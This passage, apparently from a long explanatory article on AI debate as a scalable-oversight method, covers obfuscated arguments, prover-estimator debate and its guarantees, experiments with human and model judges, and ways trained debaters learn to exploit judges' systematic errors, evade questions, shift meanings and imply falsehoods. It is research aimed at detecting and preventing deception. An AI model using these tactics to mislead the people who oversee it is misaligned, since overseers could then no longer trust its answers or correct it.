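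Barnes and Christiano don't think this example would defeat debate. The two arguments look very different, and the honest debater might be able to explain the difference to the judge. Checking a proof about a primality test is much easier than factoring, so if a capable opponent can't find a mistake in the proof, there probably isn't one. But the same opponent's failure to find a factor gives the judge no evidence either way. A judge could learn to distrust arguments that rest on hard search problems. Barnes and Christiano worry about cases like the physics questions, where they saw no such difference. They also point out that mathematicians have sometimes believed incorrect proofs for years.

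### Why the two sides sound alike

From the judge's seat, a debate about a sound argument and a debate about an obfuscated one look almost the same.

| | Sound argument for a true answer | Obfuscated argument for a false answer |
|---|---|---|
| The debater defending it | "Each step is very likely right, so trust the conclusion." | "Each step is very likely right, so trust the conclusion." |
| The debater attacking it | "There is a mistake somewhere, but I can't tell you where." | "There is a mistake somewhere, but I can't tell you where." |
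| A step that the judge checks | Always right | Almost always right |

The attacker is lying in the first column and telling the truth in the second. The judge could tell the two cases apart if assured that the attacker would have found any mistake that existed. The defender of the sound argument may not know whether the attacker would have found one, or may know it only from having seen many similar cases, and that experience is hard to convey in a debate.

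Barnes and Christiano looked for other signs that an argument is obfuscated, but honest arguments often share them. Honest arguments, like obfuscated ones, often don't follow the reasoning that led the debater to its real belief, because an expert uses shortcuts and instincts that a layperson has no reason to accept, and so has to build a longer argument for the judge. Many honest arguments are also long and depend on every step being right, as obfuscated ones do.

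A commenter suggested that the honest debater could start a new debate about whether the argument is obfuscated. The reply was that the reasons for suspecting obfuscation may also be hard to defend. For example, someone who has solved many physics problems may simply feel that one approach will get messy and another won't.

### One flaw in a thousand steps

Suppose an argument has 1,000 steps, the conclusion needs all of them, and one is false. Nobody can narrow down where the false step is, so the debaters can only pick steps at random for the judge to check. If the judge checks 20, the chance that the false step is among them is 2%.

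The judge also learns very little from 20 clean checks. Suppose the judge starts out thinking the argument is equally likely to be sound or to have one flaw. A sound argument always passes and a flawed one passes 98% of the time, so the odds move from 1 : 1 to 1 : 0.98, and the judge's confidence that the argument is sound rises from 50% to 50.5%. Reaching 95% would take 948 clean checks.

With q = 0.02, the false answer in the worked example wins 0.95 − 0.9 × 0.02 = 93% of its debates, and the true one wins 70%. The opponent would need about 280 random checks for the true answer to earn more.

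The judge can't fix this by responding differently when the checks find no flaw. A judge who accepts every argument that passes 20 checks will accept the sound argument every time and the flawed one 98% of the time. A judge who distrusts long arguments will reject both. Under any rule, the two acceptance rates differ by at most two percentage points, because 98% of the time the checks find no flaw in either argument.

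That also assumes the judge never makes mistakes. If the judge wrongly rejects one sound step in a hundred, then 20 checks of a flawless argument will turn up at least one supposed flaw 18% of the time, which is enough to hide a 2% signal.

Random checks work much better on an argument that can tolerate errors. If the conclusion fails only when at least 100 of the 1,000 steps are false, 20 random checks will expose a false conclusion at least 88% of the time.

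### What limited debaters can establish

Barnes and Christiano conclude that debate can be trusted only with arguments that are small enough, relative to the debaters' computation, that random checks would find even a single flaw, or robust enough that they fail only if many steps are wrong.

Barnes and Christiano used cross-examination to extend the PSPACE theorem to an even larger complexity class, but both versions assume debaters with unlimited computation. If the debaters can only do computations that finish in a reasonable time, the judge can trust only conclusions in the class MA, which stands for Merlin-Arthur. Merlin, who is clever but untrustworthy, writes down a proof short enough for Arthur to check. Arthur, who has limited time and can toss coins, checks it and reaches the right verdict with high probability.

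An argument that splits in two at each of 100 levels has about 10^30 steps at the bottom. The original hope was that the judge could trust the argument after following a single path through those levels, because the second debater would know which branch to follow at each split to find a flaw. If the second debater doesn't know, the judge learns almost nothing from that path about the other steps.

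Debate is also less useful within these limits, because with enough computation to check every step, both debaters could write out their arguments in full for a model trained to imitate a human checker. Barnes and Christiano believe that many important decisions have no argument that is small or robust enough. Later work has tried to get as much as possible from the arguments that do meet these conditions.

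### First reply: write the whole argument out

Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, do away with the splitting. Their simplest protocol has three steps.

1. The first debater writes out every step of its argument, each small enough for a person to judge.
2. The second debater reads all of it and points to one step.
3. The judge checks only that step. If it is right, the first debater wins.

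Obfuscation can't work here because the argument contains no large claims that would need expanding later. The theory assumes that the debaters can predict human judgements accurately, so an honest second debater can check all 1,000 steps by itself and point to the false one. That raises q from 0.02 to 1, and the judge still checks only one step. The protocol is called "doubly efficient" because it limits the work of both the judge and the honest debater, which needs only slightly more computation than it would take to work through the argument alone. The honest debater wins even against a liar with unlimited computation.

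Under these rules, the dishonest debater in the RSA-2048 example could never finish its argument, because it would have to write out a separate check for every possible factor up to about 300 digits long.

The paper also has a version of debate for cases where human judgement varies. Suppose the first debater is reviewing studies on whether caffeine helps students learn, and it leaves one out, citing a methodological flaw. It has to predict what share of people would agree that the flaw is there, say three quarters. If the second debater objects, human raters judge whether the flaw is there, and the first debater wins if the share who agree is close enough to its prediction.

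This version works only if the conclusion isn't too sensitive to small errors in such predictions, since tiny errors in thousands of steps can add up. The number of human judgements grows with K², where K measures this sensitivity, but doesn't depend on the length of the argument. Even for K = 1, the constants in the paper's protocol would require raters to judge the disputed step about 20 million times. Those constants come from a proof about how the amount of work grows, and nobody would choose them for a real system.

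The first debater can also propose the solution, such as a plan with a justification for each part. The theorems then cover problems in NP and MA, with people available to answer questions along the way. So this reply stays within the limit that Barnes and Christiano described. It lets people judge arguments inside the limit with very little effort, and it lists obfuscated arguments as an open problem when the full argument is too long to write.

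False answers with flaws that nobody can find may be common. A 2024 post, *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, explains why. A model may have learned quick ways of solving a problem from an enormous amount of training data, and an argument that reached the same answer in steps a person could judge might be as long as the data. If the model's own reasoning takes 1,000 steps, and each takes another 1,000 to justify to a person, the full argument has a million steps.

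Splitting again works only if the second debater knows which step to pick. The first debater writes out its own 1,000 steps, the second picks one, and the first expands only that one, for a total of 2,000 steps. But a dishonest first debater can fill its argument with claims that neither of them can assess, and then the second debater again has to expand all million steps.

The post discusses one possible solution. In the RSA-2048 example, the second debater could multiply two primes of its own, hide them, and ask a fresh copy of the first debater about the factors of the product. If the copy confidently denies one of the factors, it has claimed knowledge it doesn't have. This test requires solved problems that look just like the real ones. For some problems, such as certain puzzles based on cryptographic functions, even one solved example is hard to produce. A commenter also pointed out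 that the fresh copy could just say "I don't know". The reply conceded that nobody knew how to make the idea work in general, and promised a different protocol.

### Second reply: put probabilities on the subclaims

In Brown-Cohen and colleagues' prover-estimator protocol, the first debater, called the prover, still breaks the claim into subclaims. The second, called the estimator, says how likely each one is to be true and no longer has to find the flaw. The prover then has to show that the estimator's probabilities are wrong.

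*Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025) compares the liar's argument to software with all its logic in one giant function. The reviewer and the programmer can both be fairly sure that it has bugs without being able to point to any. Under the older debate rules, the reviewer would lose. Under prover-estimator debate, the reviewer can give the code a low probability of being correct, and the programmer has to find something wrong with that estimate.

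In the version of the paper from July 2026, the debate goes like this:

1. The first debater answers yes or no, and the second states a probability that the correct answer is yes.
2. The first debater says whether that probability is too low, too high or about right, and breaks the claim into subclaims.
3. The second debater gives probabilities for the subclaims, including how they depend on one another.
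4. A random draw from these probabilities marks each subclaim true or false, and a rule that both sides accept turns the marks into a verdict on the claim. The first debater gains if the verdict differs from the probability for the claim in the direction it predicted, and loses if the difference goes the other way. The amount depends on the size of the difference.
5. The first debater chooses one of the subclaims, and the debate continues from step 2 with the second debater's probability for that subclaim.
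6. At the last level, a human judgement takes the place of the random draw.

The first debater also gets a small opening reward, and the more the second debater agrees with its answer, the more likely it is to get it. The second debater loses whatever the first gains. The stakes rise at every level by a factor of ρ (rho). With ρ = 4 and three levels, the opening reward is 1/256, the stakes in the next three rounds are 1/64, 1/16 and 1/4, and the stake in the final check is 1.

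Suppose the argument with 1,000 steps and one flaw is arranged in three levels, with each claim split into ten subclaims. The first debater answers yes when the correct answer is no, and offers ten subclaims that must all hold. The second debater knows that one of them is false but not which one. It gives the answer a 0% chance of being right and each subclaim a 90% chance of being true, and specifies that exactly one of the ten is false. These probabilities are consistent with each other, so the first debater gains nothing from the comparison in step 4.

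The first debater's other option is to bet that the 90% for some subclaim is wrong. If it bets that 90% is too low, it wins 0.1 when the subclaim is true, which happens nine times in ten, and loses 0.9 when the subclaim is false. On average it wins 0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 0. Betting that 90% is too high also wins nothing on average. To do better, the first debater would have to know something about where the flaw is, and in an obfuscated argument it doesn't.

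### What this guarantees against false answers

The general theorem has the same shape. Whatever strategy the first debater adopts, some second debater can limit its average payoff to about

P(answer is correct) / ρ^(d+1)

where d is the number of levels. The second debater does this by giving probabilities that the first can't tell apart from the truth. With ρ = 4 and three levels, a first debater that is right on every question can earn 1/256 on average, and one that is right on 80% can earn about 1/320. Against a second debater that plays this well, obfuscated answers therefore don't pay, even though nobody ever finds their flaws. Developers can also compare the first debater's payoff with the 1/256 it should be earning, which tells them whether training has worked without an answer key.

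The guarantee holds only on average over the training questions. The second debater also needs computation that grows with 2^(3s), where s is the number of subclaims at each level, although the paper describes this computation as comparable to the first debater's. For ten subclaims that factor is about a billion, so each claim can split into only a few subclaims.

The proof shows that a good second debater exists, but it doesn't give a practical way to find one. It constructs the debater using a procedure that needs the correct answers at every step, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues note that nobody could run this procedure.

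The two debaters also need to know the same things. A commenter on the 2025 post asked what happens if the first debater knows where the flaw is and the second doesn't. Irving replied that the theory assumes two copies of the same model, or something close to it. If the first debater is a stronger or very different model, the guarantee fails.

### Why a true answer needs a stable argument

The second debater can use the same probabilities against an honest opponent. Suppose that the correct answer is yes and all 1,000 steps are true. A dishonest second debater gives the answer a 0% chance, but gives each of the ten subclaims a 90% chance and says that exactly one of them fails. It gives each claim at the next level 99%, and each step at the last level 99.9%. These probabilities are consistent at every level, so the honest debater gains nothing until the final check. There the estimate is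 wrong by 0.1%, so the second debater loses only 0.001, even though its estimate of the answer was completely false.

In an argument with a thousand steps, the honest debater earns 0.001 and the liar with the obfuscated argument earns nothing on average. Both fall well short of the 1/256 (about 0.004) that an honest debater with a suitable argument should earn, so the true answer loses along with the false one.

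A suitable argument is one where small errors in the subclaims can't add up to a large error in the conclusion. The July 2026 paper calls an argument ρ-stable if the following holds at every split, starting from the true answers to the subclaims:

if each subclaim, taken by itself, is wrong with probability at most ε, then the conclusion is wrong with probability at most ρ × ε

When a conclusion needs ten subclaims to all be true, ρ is 10, because a 10% chance of error in each can make the conclusion certain to fail. For a claim that rests on a majority of papers, with 66 out of 99 in favour, ρ is only about 4. A dishonest second debater can overturn that claim only if 17 of the 66 are flawed. Even if it spreads the doubt evenly, it has to give each of the 66 about a one-in-four chance of being flawed. An honest first debater can then pick one of those papers and point out that the second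 debater's estimate of the chance that it is sound is about 25 percentage points too low.

This is also why the stakes rise by a factor of ρ at each level. In a ρ-stable argument, a lie can shrink by at most a factor of ρ from one level to the next. The stakes rise as fast as the lie can shrink, so the second debater can't gain by spreading the lie over several levels.

An earlier version of the paper had an error in its main theorem because it defined stability using conditional probabilities, the chance that each subclaim is true given that the ones before it are true. The corrected definition uses marginal probabilities, the chance that each subclaim is true taken by itself. The protocol relies on marginal probabilities because the debate continues with a single subclaim and the second debater's probability for that one alone. Chen, Li and Xun, who were not among the original authors,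 found and fixed the error. The 2025 post by Brown-Cohen and Irving describes the older version, so its account of stability and scoring is out of date.

Chen, Li and Xun then worked with Brown-Cohen on the simpler rules in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*. Li and colleagues also prove that better rules of this kind wouldn't get past the limit. Suppose the judge and an honest opponent can find out whether a step is right only by consulting human judgement, one question at a time. To reach the right verdict with probability 1 − ε, they need at least

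(1 − 2ε) × ρ^d

questions between them. For the argument arranged as three levels of ten, ρ^d is 1,000, so being right 90% of the time takes at least 800 questions. This puts the calculation about random checks on a firm footing, since no cleverer way of choosing steps does much better. If ρ is 4 at each of the three levels, 52 questions might be enough.

To do better, a protocol would have to use something beyond the answers to such questions. Li and colleagues mention that the second debater might exploit the first one's limited computation. Mathematicians have got around similar limits by using the inner workings of the checking procedure, but Li and colleagues think it implausible that anyone could do that with human judgement.

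### A first attempt with language models

In *When Debate Fails*, an AAAI symposium paper, Guan and Hou (2026) trained language models in prover-estimator debate to test whether the theory's guarantees hold in practice. Their questions came from QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about long passages. Both debaters started as copies of the one-billion-parameter Llama 3.2, and a stronger model, GPT-5 mini or Gemini 2.0 Flash, served as the judge at the last step.

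They trained the two debaters differently. At every iteration, they adjusted the estimator to bring its probabilities closer to the stronger model's verdicts on the subclaims. Every fifth iteration, they updated the prover using reinforcement learning, with a penalty for drifting too far from the original model. They updated the estimator more often because the theory requires it to keep up with the prover.

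Neither debater learned much. The estimator's accuracy stayed around 0.6 over as many as 100 iterations. The prover's average reward was mostly negative, and its behaviour hardly changed. Models with three and eight billion parameters did no better, and the largest took four days to run 120 iterations. In a sample debate by the three-billion-parameter model, the prover's subclaims had little to do with the claims they were supposed to support, and the estimator gave nearly everything a probability close to 50%.

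Guan and Hou say that these results don't refute the protocol. They attribute the failures, which they call structural, to a mismatch between the incentives in the theory and what models can learn through reinforcement learning. But they also list the small models and shallow debates among the likely causes, and the experiment can't separate these explanations. If the prover can't break a claim into relevant parts, the experiment can't show whether the incentives work. The debates also contained no deliberately hidden flaws, so the experiment didn't test obfuscation, which the protocol is meant to solve.

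However, the existence of a winning honest strategy doesn't guarantee that training will lead debaters to the correct answers. Lechner and colleagues construct cases where such a strategy exists but two opposed debaters never learn the correct answers, while two cooperating debaters would learn them after a fixed number of mistakes.

### Barnes's objection

In a comment on the 2025 post, Barnes praised the technical work but argued that it shouldn't much change anyone's view of whether obfuscated arguments are a problem. The protocol doesn't solve the examples in the original write-up, where Barnes and Christiano had asked for a way to tell certain honest arguments from obfuscated ones. The hard part was accepting those honest arguments, since a judge can keep false ones from winning by rejecting every argument that might be obfuscated. Prover-estimator debate is much less crude than that,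 but it still rejects honest arguments that are too long and too fragile, as the physics arguments seemed to be. Irving agreed with Barnes's comment. Barnes also found the paper's title, *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, a bit misleading. The July 2026 version has the same title, though the aim stated in its abstract is only to "mitigate" the problem.

The disagreement is partly about which failure matters more. Jacob Pfau, who had worked with Irving on the safety case for debate, asked why the result shouldn't count as a significant advance for people who already thought obfuscation threatened only the acceptance of true answers. A developer worried about a model learning to lie benefits if training stops rewarding obfuscated lies, but one who also needs the true answer to a hard question benefits less if neither answer can win.

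Barnes thinks things could still turn out well, for instance if obfuscated arguments are rare in practice. The recipe for making them may not work for every claim, and there may be a compact and stable argument for most things that a model knows. Barnes also allows that the honest debaters in the physics experiments may have used the wrong tactics and could have relied more on independent lines of evidence.

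The other is a protocol that detects whether the debaters would know where to look if there were a flaw. The two sides in the RSA-2048 example differ in this way. A debater who understands the mathematics can quickly tell whether a lemma in the primality proof is right, but doesn't know where to look for the factors. Such a protocol would let judges trust some long and fragile arguments, but nobody has found one.

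Experiments so far provide little evidence about how common the problem is. Irving thinks most studies since the original physics debates have been too weak to detect it. Barnes wants studies that test whether well-trained judges who engage deeply with each question nearly always reach the right answer, which is a much higher bar than beating a baseline by a significant margin. Pfau suggested testing debaters on questions such as whether a textbook uses one theorem to prove another, where the debaters can see the proof and the judge can't. A dishonest debater could then offer a valid proof that isn't the one in the book, and the honest debater would have to convince the judge using only a sense of which proof is more natural.

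## What if the judge cannot be corrected?

A judge may accept a false answer even after the second debater finds the flaw and explains it. This differs from an obfuscated argument, which wins because the second debater can't find the flaw. In the worked example, the false answer's win rate after the judge has heard the refutation, f, was 5%. If f rises above the true answer's win rate, training rewards the false answer however good the opponent is. Whether that happens depends mostly on the kind of mistakes the judge makes.

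### Random and systematic errors

Suppose the judge gets distracted in one debate in five and gives the opposite of the intended verdict. In the worked example, the true answer's win rate drops from 70% to 62%, and the refuted false answer's rises from 5% to 23%. If the judge reverses a share e of verdicts at random, the gap between the two win rates is multiplied by 1 − 2e, so the true answer stays ahead as long as e is below one half. Developers need more debates to see the difference, but training still favors the true answer.

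A judge with systematic errors gets the same claims wrong every time. If it is wrong about only 2% of questions, it scores very well on a test. But the first debater picks its own answer and argument, and learns from the reward which ones work. *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, a post from the UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), warns that skilled debaters might steer away from the questions people normally meet and towards strange ones, most of which fall within the small share that people get wrong. The judge's test score would then not indicate its error rate during training.

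### Eights and nines

The 2018 handwritten-digit experiment is dated. It used a small image classifier as the judge and a search program instead of trained debaters. But it is simple enough that we can see exactly which lies won.

Irving and colleagues trained the judge on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, and froze it before the debates. In training, it saw only a few randomly chosen pixels of each image. After the honest player and the liar had revealed their pixels, the judge chose whichever of their two digits it rated more likely. The players could reveal only pixels that were part of the written digit. Before each move, the program tested 10,000 continuations against the judge itself. The liar tried all nine wrong digits for each image and won if any of them fooled the judge.

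With six pixels, debate raised the judge's accuracy from 59.4% to 88.9%, which leaves 11.1% of images on which some lie beat the honest player. The judge's errors were scattered across the digits when the pixels were random, but the successful lies in debate clustered on 8 and 9. It was especially easy to pass off a 5 as an 8, or a 4 as a 9.

A 5 looks much like an 8 with some strokes missing. To prove that a digit wasn't an 8, the honest player needed to show a black pixel where an 8 would have a stroke. The honest player could see such pixels, but the rules didn't allow showing them. Irving and colleagues thought the pattern was probably an artefact of this rule, in which case a better rule would remove it.

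The judge had also learned from random pixels, so it read pixels that a player had chosen to mislead it as if they were random. *Quantilized debate and consultancy in image environments 2*, a later remake of the experiment, measures how much harm this does. Its judge sees 4 of an image's 36 cells, and the test images include clothes and small photographs as well as digits. The remake compares debate with consultancy, in which a single debater argues unopposed.

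When the judge was frozen, the consultant's answers were true less often the harder it searched for persuasive evidence, with declines of 3.1% to 22.8% across six sets of images. In debate, accuracy stayed roughly flat because the opponent undid most of the exploitation. But debate never did more than 2.9% better than a consultant that did not select its evidence. The opponent mainly kept the judge from being fooled and added little information of its own.

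The remake then trained the judge on the evidence the players chose, correcting it with the true label after each game. On digits, a judge trained with a consultant reached 95.8% accuracy and one trained on two-turn debates reached 92.3%, compared with 60.6% for the frozen judge on random cells. So training can repair this kind of weakness, and after training, debate had no advantage over consultancy. But this training requires the correct answers, and developers want debate for questions where they don't have them.

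### What the judge already believes

People tend to judge an argument by whether they already believe its conclusion rather than by whether the conclusion follows. Psychologists call this belief bias. For example, many people accept "all flowers need water, roses need water, so roses are flowers" because roses are flowers. The reasoning is invalid, since dogs also need water and are not flowers.

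Belief bias matters in debate when the first debater opens with a false claim that the judge already believes. The refutation may rest on premises that both debaters accept but the judge doesn't, and because a debate follows only one line of argument, the debaters may never justify them. Irving and colleagues thought that debate must work above some level of judging skill, but that nobody knew whether people reach it. They suggested choosing judges who are good at thinking of alternatives to a premise, training judges, or asking them what is known instead of what they believe, which has raised scores on science tests. They also expected trained debaters to learn to influence the bias, which would help if bias is easier to reduce than to amplify, and hurt otherwise.

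Carro and colleagues designed their 2026 experiments around this problem. For each of ten topics, they wrote ten pairs of opposing statements, chosen so that a false general belief would make the false statement in each pair seem plausible. For instance, someone who thinks supersonic aircraft have never existed is likely to believe that US policy in the 1970s was about exploratory research rather than restricting an existing market. About half of the judges started with the false general belief. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for opposite statements, each taking three turns of up to 100 words.

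The experiment had 507 participants across five versions. In the main version, where accuracy rose to 57.6%, debate changed far more beliefs from wrong to right than from right to wrong. A single model arguing for an assigned answer made no real difference, with accuracy going from 51.3% to 48.8%. Judges were more accurate when they were confident. After a debate, 61.3% of all judgments were right, compared with 75% of those made with a confidence of at least 85 out of 100. Developers could reward debaters only on confident verdicts, but they would have to discard nearly three quarters of the verdicts. A quarter of the rest would still be wrong, and training would push debaters toward producing those errors.

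The model judges were harder to correct. Carro and colleagues gave some of them a false general belief through their instructions. Debate moved Claude Sonnet 4 further towards the belief it was given. With a false belief, it chose the right statement 13.1% of the time before the debate and 8.1% after it. With a true belief, it went from 91.4% to 93.4%. GPT-5.2 with a false belief fell from 16.7% to 5.6%, but Gemini 2.5 Pro rose from 3.5% to 20.2%. The instructions asked the judges to stay true to the assigned view and also to change their minds if given strong enough reasons. Some of their resistance may therefore come from following instructions, and may be weak evidence of how these models treat beliefs of their own.

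Judges may also believe that the model is usually right. In the critic form of debate, the judge always knows which answer the stronger model chose. *Confirmation Bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) studied how that knowledge affects people. The researchers gave 106 freelancers 48 questions on contract law, evidence law, surgery and the constructed language Lojban. The freelancers read GPT-4's answer, then researched the question online. Half also got research guidance from GPT-4, but this gave them no overall advantage. Both groups became more confident in GPT-4's answer after their research, even when that answer was wrong.

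In an earlier experiment by the same team, GPT-3.5 alone got 75% of questions right. People who could chat with it got 69%, and people who also read one argument for each side got 73%. Both groups would have done at least as well by accepting whatever it told them. The experiment didn't test a full debate, since neither side answered the other's objections. But Recchia and colleagues identify a strategy that can be mistaken for good judging, in which judges answer the question themselves if they know the answer and otherwise defer to the model. Such a judge scores well while the model is mostly right but, when deferring, rewards its mistakes as much as its correct answers.

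### Arguments the judge cannot follow

Suppose a debate concerns a proof thousands of pages long, in an area of mathematics the judge has never studied. One debater claims to have found the first mistake. After several exchanges, the dispute narrows to a few lines about "free functors" and "left adjoints". The debaters agree that the free functor is the left adjoint of a forgetful functor, that forgetful functors are unique, and that left adjoints are unique. One of them denies that the free functor is unique. The judge can see that this is inconsistent without knowing what the technical terms mean.

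Irving and colleagues give this example and admit that it should leave readers uneasy. Nobody knew whether people are good at checking logic full of words they don't understand, or whether a debater could slip in a step that only looks logical. A debate might also have 100 statements when the judge can keep only three in mind. In theory that is fine, just as a beginner can check a game of Go move by move, but people may judge badly this way.

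The harder cases are those nobody can reduce to mechanical steps. Weighing many pieces of weak evidence, for example, takes some grasp of probability. If the judge lacks it, a debater must first convince the judge that the method is sound, which may be impossible. The refutation of a false answer then uses concepts as unfamiliar to the judge as the answer itself, and the judge can only go by which debater sounds better.

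For these cases, Irving and colleagues want the judge to reward a debater who successfully argues that the question can't be settled. They consider honest ignorance acceptable but successful lies potentially disastrous. If pleading ignorance is too easy, though, debaters will do it all the time and debate will be useless. Developers would notice that, but they might not notice when a debater should have admitted ignorance and didn't, if its opponent couldn't win by pointing this out.

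### Evasion, misleading implications and shifting meanings

Judges also failed in OpenAI's debates between people, though more because of how the debaters argued. In *Writeup*, Barnes, Christiano and colleagues describe the work that led to the discovery of obfuscated arguments. They took their questions from the book *Thinking Physics*, and wanted judges to find the right answer more than 90% of the time with at most ten minutes' reading. At first, the debaters exchanged short written statements, but these debates didn't work reliably even when bright, motivated judges spent about an hour on them.

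One reason was that debaters could evade questions. In a debate about a melting iceberg, the honest debater asked whether the water level would stay the same if the density of the ice varied. The dishonest debater avoided answering by pretending not to understand and asking another question. Judges lost track of which objections each side had answered, and the debaters mostly repeated their best points.

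To prevent this, the team gave debates a fixed structure:

1. Both debaters state an argument at the same time, made up of two to four claims and at most 250 characters long.
2. Each may object to parts of the other's argument.
3. Each concedes or challenges the objections to their own argument.
4. One challenged objection becomes the subject of the next round.
5. Whoever wins the last round wins the debate.

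Under these rules, the dishonest debater can't change the subject, and by the end the judge has only a narrow claim to consider. Both sides also have to build their own case. Earlier, when a dishonest debater chose how to frame the problem, the honest one often ended up only attacking that framing.

The structure made misleading implications harder to deal with, though. A dishonest debater can make claims that are all true but together suggest something false, and the honest debater has to pick a single claim to attack. The rules that Barnes and Christiano describe address this with a meta-debate. Every round includes an extra question about which answer the claims in that round support, and the honest debater can choose to debate that question and explain why the implication is misleading.

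The most persistent problem was claims whose meaning shifts. Suppose an iceberg is floating in a tub, and air escapes from a bubble inside it. The dishonest debater argues that the iceberg sinks lower, displaces more water, and makes the tub overflow. If "the iceberg" means only the ice, it does displace more water, but that doesn't imply an overflow. If it means the ice plus the air inside, displacing more water would imply an overflow, but the displacement doesn't increase. The dishonest debater switches to whichever meaning defends the part under attack. The honest debater can try to explain the trick, but this is hard in 250 characters and often didn't work. Judges can't just punish vague claims, because honest debaters make them too.

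The solution to this ambiguity was to let the honest debater cross-examine a saved copy of its opponent. The copy isn't told which part of the argument is under attack, so it can't choose the convenient meaning. If it answers "only the ice", the honest debater attacks the step from displacement to overflow. If it answers "the ice and the air", the honest debater attacks the claim that displacement increased. The honest debater can also ask the question about ten times and, if the answers differ, show the judge the contradiction.

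Barnes and colleagues thought cross-examination helped in several real debates, but they didn't measure how much. They also thought debaters might still get around cross-examination with some mix of evasion and inconsistency.

Even a judge who makes no mistakes can reward the wrong debater if the scoring rule is bad. Suppose the honest debater correctly gives a claim a 98% chance of being true, and the dishonest one gives it 99.99%. If the judge gives the win to whoever was closer to the outcome, the dishonest debater wins 98% of the time. Barnes and Christiano therefore scored probabilities with a rule that heavily penalizes overconfidence in the rare cases where the claim is false.

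Rules could fix these problems because the judges could see each mistake once a debater had traced it to a narrow claim with a fixed meaning. The rules don't help a judge who is wrong about that claim.

### Does more argument help?

If a judge rejects a sound refutation, another round gives the second debater another chance, but it also gives the first debater one. Kenton and colleagues tested a rebuttal turn with a deliberately weakened judge. Training with the weakened judge and a rebuttal produced nearly the same accuracy as training with the normal judge and no rebuttal. But in both cases, the judge's verdicts matched the correct answers less well as training went on. The decline was about as fast with the weakened judge, and it started from a lower point. The extra turn made up for some of the judge's weakness but didn't stop the debaters from learning to hack the judge.

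*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* found that, without training, rebuttals made no measurable difference. Its judges assessed answers to 976 programming problems and 120 visual puzzles, and could see the whole problem. The critic was free to agree with the first debater. In the three pairings of models where the critic helped, nearly all the benefit came from its first statement. Judges endorsed wrong answers 7.3 to 10 percentage points less often than under consultancy, and rejected right answers about as often. Accepting fewer wrong answers is the more important improvement for training, because a model learns to repeat a wrong answer that the judge accepts.

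In the other two pairings, the judge was about as accurate with a critic as without one. The critic was no better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and when it was present, the judge checked the answer for itself less often, by tens of percentage points. Further rounds would give such a judge more claims to summarise. It needs a better critic and the habit of checking the critic's claims, and developers can test for both in advance on problems with known answers. Five pairings are too few to establish a general rule, and on questions that no program can check, the judge's habits may matter more or less than they did here.

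### More judges

According to Condorcet's jury theorem, a majority vote can be far more reliable than the individual voters. Adding judges reduces random errors, but it reinforces errors the judges share. If seven judges are each right 60% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority is right 71% of the time. With 101 judges, it is right about 98% of the time. But if each judge is right only 40% of the time, the majority is right 29% of the time with seven judges and 2% with 101.

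Carro and colleagues grouped their human judges after the debates and counted votes. Majority voting raised accuracy from 43.1% to 62.5%, and weighting votes by confidence raised it from 45.8% to 65.3%, compared with 57.6% for single judges after a debate. Letting people discuss the case afterwards did not improve accuracy. Among model judges, panels of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 got 53.8% right by majority vote, barely better than chance, and panels of seven were not significantly better. In half of these panels, a majority held the false belief, and voting preserved it.

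Making identical judges reach a consensus lowered their accuracy from 49.0% to 44.0%, mainly because accuracy dropped from 92.6% to 81.9% in panels whose majority held the true belief. Discussion helped only in mixed panels, where seven judges drawn from different models and given different personas improved from 58.3% to 64.3%. The experiment varied the models and personas together, so it can't separate their effects.

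*Judge hacking in recursive debate protocols*, a 2026 paper by Voudouris, Witte and Akata, makes a theoretical case for diverse juries. As Carro and colleagues describe it, the paper shows that systematic judge errors could let dishonest debaters win, argues that diverse juries could reduce the problem, and predicts that larger panels won't help if their members share the same biases. It also calls for juries that hold up against the worst claims a debater could reach. Carro and colleagues couldn't test whether their juries did, because they assigned their debaters' statements.

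An invented example shows why the worst case matters. Suppose each judge has blind spots for 10% of false claims and will accept those claims whatever the opponent says, and that the first debater can choose among 20 plausible false answers to each question.

| Panel, deciding by majority | A given false answer gets through | At least one of the 20 gets through |
|---|---|---|
| One judge | 10% | 88% |
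| Three judges with unrelated blind spots | 2.8% | 43% |
| Seven judges with unrelated blind spots | 0.3% | 5% |
| Seven identical judges | 10% | 88% |

A single judge who correctly judges 90% of false claims still gives a trained debater an error to exploit on most questions. Seven really different judges remove nearly all of these openings, but seven copies of one model remove none. Real panels fall in between. Mixing models can remove the quirks of any one model, and mixing people can remove the prejudices of one group, but neither removes a mistake that nearly everyone makes.

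### Letting the opponent overrule the judge

For the mistakes that remain, *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* proposes letting the second debater mark some questions as unreliable. Suppose developers assume that people are wrong about at most 1% of questions, but don't know which ones. The second debater may then mark up to 1% of all possible questions. When the debate comes down to a marked question, the second debater decides the answer instead of the judge. If the debaters have unlimited computing power, the first can win only with an argument that would survive errors on any 1% of questions. A lie that depends on a common human prejudice fails, because the second debater marks the questions where that prejudice matters.

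Nobody could write out such a list of questions, so a saved copy of the second debater would take its place, as in cross-examination. For each question that comes up, the copy would determine whether to reject the judge's answer, and spot checks would keep it from rejecting too many. But the copy would have to work out a great deal in advance, which could be very hard.

The rule could also defeat true answers. A commenter under the post pointed out that the questions relevant to any one dispute are a tiny fraction of all questions, so the second debater might be able to mark them all. The size of the allowance also depends on what counts as a typical question. People who err on 1% of the questions they usually face might err on a much larger share of those that debaters bring them.

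Another commenter asked how anyone could check the 1% allowance without knowing the correct answers. One reply was to compare ordinary judges with larger teams of experts who have more time. The other was to increase the allowance until debate stopped being useful, then reduce it a little. The second method would show how large the allowance can be, but people might still make more mistakes than it covers.

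## Which true answers does the training discourage?

Training steers the first debater away from a true answer whenever some other answer wins more debates. This can happen because a false answer wins too often, as in an obfuscated argument, or because the true answer wins too rarely. If the true answer wins only 20% of its debates, a false answer that wins 25% still earns more. Theorists call a set of debate rules sound if false answers can't win under it, and complete if true answers can. Rules that make false answers harder to defend often make some true answers harder to defend as well.

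Sometimes a persuasive critic talks the judge out of a correct solution. Other true answers would be hard to defend even against a mediocre critic, because they depend on something that is hard to show in a debate.

### What experts know from experience

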